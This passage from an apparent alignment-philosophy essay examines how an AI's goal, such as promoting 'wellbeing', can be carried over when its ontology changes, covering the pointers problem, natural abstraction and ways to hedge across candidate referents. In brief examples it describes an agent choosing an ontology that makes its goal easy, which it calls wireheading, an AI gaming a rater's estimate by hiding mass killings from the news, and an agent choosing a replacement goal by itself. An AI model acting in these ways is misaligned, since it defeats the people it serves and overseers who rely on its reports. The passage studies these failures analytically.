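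The hardest cases in Pärnpuu's division involve theories whose concepts don't correspond at all. He follows Paul Feyerabend, who held that there is no logical relation between the concepts of Newton's theory and those of Einstein's. Pärnpuu concludes that an agent would have to understand both theories to carry a goal from one to the other. Feyerabend's claim seems too strong for "mass". Relativity has two candidates for what the word refers to, and they nearly coincide at everyday speeds, so a goal about the mass of cars would hardly be affected. The choice between them matters at extreme speeds, and a powerful agent that maximizes something is likely to end up in extreme conditions.

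Pärnpuu treats goals whose object does not exist separately. Someone might ask an agent to find his sister when he has no sister. Or people who believe that witches cause disease might build an agent to kill witches and judge its success by the level of disease. The agent would eventually notice that killing witches does not reduce disease. If its final goal was to reduce disease, it has lost only a mistaken means and should target bacteria and viruses instead. But if its final goal was to get rid of witches, its new science gives it no reason to care about disease.

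Pärnpuu also discusses changes of context, such as when an agent that drives people to work learns how small the Earth is compared with the universe. He suggests that the agent could run simulations under the old and new models and keep the one under which it achieves its goal more often. This is risky because the agent may choose the ontology in which its goal is easiest to achieve, which would be a roundabout form of wireheading.

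Pärnpuu reports a classification by Stuart Armstrong in which the harmless case is an AI that can't make sense of the world at all, since it can't do much. The most dangerous case is an AI that still works competently after its goal has picked up a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers a person and an AI with different ontologies, rather than a single agent whose ontology changes. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he starts by observing that people mostly value latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, a person may hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

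He finds it hard to reconcile two plausible claims about such values. People want the world to be a certain way, not just to believe that it is. But what they value can't be a complete physical state of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. They seem to value people, trees and other things in their own model of the world, some of which may not exist. An AI that uses a person's model may predict the world badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

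The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables that a person's values depend on. This is a question about reference in the language of statistical models. Wentworth thinks some variables clearly have a referent. "Tree" corresponds to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree gives information about others. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing, in which case an AI cannot fulfill a person's wish for ghosts to be happy.

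His example shows why the distinction between a value and an estimate matters. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to the few worlds where she happens to see mass graves on the news, but misses the killings in the others. The AI learns to prefer worlds where mass killings don't make the news. She would be horrified by this result, which comes from optimizing her estimate of how good the world is.

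A review published with *The Pointers Problem* compares it with de Blanc's paper and suggests a formal solution. The designers would fix one loose model of the world that contains the things people value. Each detailed hypothesis the AI considers would have to include a translation into that model, and the AI would value each detailed state by its translation. This resembles de Blanc's procedure, except that the translation is part of each hypothesis from the start.

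The solution works only if the fixed model is compatible with whatever turns out to be true. If the model requires every person to have a quantity of pleasant feeling, then every hypothesis must include one, even if people's brains contain no such thing. Such an agent could go wrong in the same way as the diamond machine that could consider only classical atoms and concluded that it was living in a simulation.

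People can face the same difficulty. Someone might justify nearly all her values by the need to make her ancestors happy, because she believes they are still around, and then stop believing it. Participants in the debate over the pointers problem have described several possible responses. She might give up everything she had justified this way, keep the same values on another basis, keep a more abstract idea of honouring her ancestors, or keep most of her values and revise only those that her old belief had distorted.

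Suppose a woman used to settle family quarrels because she believed they upset her grandmother's spirit, and she no longer believes in spirits. She may still want to settle the quarrels, since she also cares about her living relatives, but she may stop spending her savings on offerings. Both choices depend on what else she cares about and what she is willing to endorse after thinking it over. The fact that "my grandmother's spirit" refers to nothing doesn't determine either one.

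### Whether learners converge on the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if capable learners tended to arrive at the same concepts, as Wentworth thinks they often will. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so very different minds will adopt roughly the same ones. In his example of a gas, the chaotic motion of the molecules soon makes most facts about them useless for prediction. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy, volume and number of particles, still help. An alien or a machine that wanted to predict the gas would use the same quantities.

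Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) describes what would follow if the hypothesis failed completely. An AI could not represent human concepts accurately, so it could not reliably follow instructions in human words, let alone share human values. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AIs will have alien concepts where it matters most.

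Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he expects some overlap and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts related to action, and least for those that depend on the thinker's own make-up. For example, a machine might lack the concept of something being easy to understand because it has nothing like the human experience of effort. He puts human values in this last group.

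Lucius Bushnaq replied in the same discussion that an AI needs to represent people's professed values to predict what they say and do, even when they fail to live up to those values. Similarly, knowing the correct answer to a mathematics problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. This is a good reason to expect an AI trained on human text to have some concept of wellbeing. But an AI can use that concept only for predicting people while aiming at something else. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably point an AI in an intended direction, even if human concepts translate well, and Wentworth agrees. Convergence would therefore make P6 easier to satisfy, but it would not be enough to make P6 true.

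Physics also gives reasons for caution. Even for a gas, someone has to decide which details to ignore, and observers working at different scales might decide differently. An old theory also doesn't always emerge smoothly from a new one. When Planck's constant shrinks towards zero in the equations for two interfering beams of particles, the bright and dark bands get narrower without limit rather than fading, and only their average approaches what classical physics predicts. If theories of different scales connect this awkwardly, a learner with more data might end up with a patchwork of ontologies, each useful at its own scale.

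This objection is less damaging for trees than for the natural abstraction hypothesis in general. Trees and chairs exist on the same scale as people, and an AI that deals with people needs to model that scale whatever it believes about quantum fields. The present evidence for convergence is limited in a similar way. Different image-recognition networks learn similar detectors for edges and curves, but they learn them from photographs that people chose to take.

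"Wellbeing" may be more like "chair" than "energy". An office chair, a stool and an aeroplane seat have little in common physically, and people group them together because one person can sit on each. A learner with no interest in sitting might never form the concept. An agent could still learn the concept from people, but if it stopped paying attention to what they use it for, a more accurate science of materials would not help it decide what counts as a chair.

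*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) rightly criticizes work on natural abstraction for using too few concrete examples and tying its mathematics to them too loosely. The gas example is precise because physicists know which quantities predict a gas's behavior and why the others don't. Nobody has shown anything comparable for wellbeing, and if Alexandrova is right that the meaning of "wellbeing" changes with context, there may be no single summary for different learners to find.

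### Trained systems

The older proposals assumed that programmers would write down the agent's goal. De Blanc says explicitly that a programmer looks at the first ontology, which he understands, and assigns a utility to each state. The agent translates this utility function whenever its ontology changes. Yudkowsky imagined a more gradual process, but his programmers could still state what they wanted, and the AI's goal system stored their statements as claims about Friendliness.

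Today's language models have no hand-written utility function of this kind for de Blanc's procedure to start from. Whatever they pursue results from their training. To translate the wellbeing agent's goal, someone would first have to find out what that goal was and which of the agent's internal states, if any, represent wellbeing.

Such a search may fail even when a system performs well. Pärnpuu raises this problem for AIXI, whose hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs. One of them might predict exactly which actions produce diamonds without containing any part that stands for diamond. A network's concept could also be too rough to serve as a goal, since it becomes only as detailed as the training task requires. If a crude concept of wellbeing is enough to predict the next word or please a rater, training puts little pressure on the system to develop a better one.

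Recent experiments show that finding a concept in a network is not enough to control it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) examined methods that look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that researchers try to match with known concepts. A feature usually responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Changing a feature to steer the network often affected many concepts, even in idealised conditions. Strengthening a feature for wellbeing might therefore change other things too, even if the feature responds only to wellbeing.

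That study tested whether researchers can separate and manipulate concepts, not whether an agent keeps aiming at the same thing in new conditions. A direct test of P6 would have to separate wellbeing, reports and ratings. Researchers could train several agents on cases in which all three agree, then give them cases in which the reports are misleading. Between the two stages, they could teach some of the agents a new science of the brain, then compare all the agents' plans as well as their statements. If only the agents taught the new science switched to pursuing reports, the ontology change would be the likely cause. If all of them did, they were probably aiming at reports from the start.

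*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* holds that human languages lack words for many of the concepts that language models learn, and it proposes constructing new words for them to improve communication with the models. On a causal theory, introducing such a word would be something like a baptism, with an internal state of the model as the sample. The word could help people discuss what the model represents, but it would refer to the model's concept, and people would still need to find out whether that concept refers to W.

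### When the referent splits or fails

Even if the agent aims at W and treats its description as fallible, the new science may show that "wellbeing" has several candidate referents, or none. Evidence about the referent then can't fully specify the agent's goal, so the agent needs another rule for what to do next. It could defer to people, hedge across the candidates, drop the goal, or keep the role that the goal played.

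Deferring to people seems sensible when they understand the alternatives. If affect and life evaluation diverge, the agent can explain the difference to its designers and ask which they want it to promote. It should not assume their answer reveals what "wellbeing" meant all along, because they may be deciding for the first time. Yudkowsky's figures for asking assumed that the programmers already knew the answer.

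The agent must also decide whose answer counts, and whether to follow what people do or what they would say on reflection. Pärnpuu notes that a machine built a few centuries ago might have learned from people's behaviour that slaves were not persons. Following people's ideals avoids that mistake, but the result might be so unfamiliar that nobody would want to live with it. The agent may also learn that its programmers are unreliable, perhaps because of a prejudice they never noticed. Yudkowsky called this a philosophical crisis and thought an AI would need more than external reference semantics to get through it.

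**Hedging** means choosing plans that do reasonably well on every candidate. Different ways of hedging can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent has three plans and two candidates for wellbeing, with invented scores.

| Plan | Affect | Life evaluation | Average | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 32 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 63 |

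An agent that maximizes the average chooses plan A, which leaves people with a very poor view of their own lives. One that maximizes the lowest score rejects A but is indifferent between B and C, although C is better on one candidate and no worse on the other. One that maximizes the product chooses C. The product also has the advantage that changing the number of points on a scale does not change how it ranks the plans. If life evaluation were measured on a scale with twice as many points, all three products would double, but plan C would replace plan A as the plan with the highest average. The product still requires scores with a meaningful zero.

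If an agent hedges between candidate referents of "wellbeing" because it doesn't know which one the term refers to, it can give each a probability and update on evidence. If it hedges because the reference is indeterminate, there is no fact for those probabilities to be about, so the weights express a compromise, as in Yudkowsky's example of numbers that are probabilities in name only. The compromise may be reasonable, but the agent can't discover the correct weights by doing more neuroscience.

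**Dropping the goal** is right when the agent has nothing left to pursue, as with the search for a sister who never existed. It is also safer than inventing a substitute that nobody asked for. But the agent may drop a goal too early. Later research might show that "wellbeing" referred to W after all, and an agent that has stopped caring about W will have no reason to reconsider. An agent that suspends its plans and tells its designers what it has found can still return to the goal.

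The woman **keeps the role** if she goes on settling quarrels after she stops believing in her ancestors' spirits. Similarly, someone in the eighteenth century might want to know whether animals have souls before he decides to eat meat. Many people would say it's true that nothing has a soul, but telling him so would mislead him if he concluded that animals don't matter. It would be more helpful to address his reason for asking, for example by discussing whether animals can suffer.

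The wellbeing agent could similarly replace its empty goal with whatever people have reason to want for one another. This protects what people cared about better than searching for the nearest neural process would. But several replacements could play the same role, and someone has to choose among them. If the agent chooses its new goal by itself, the people who gave it the old one may not accept the choice.
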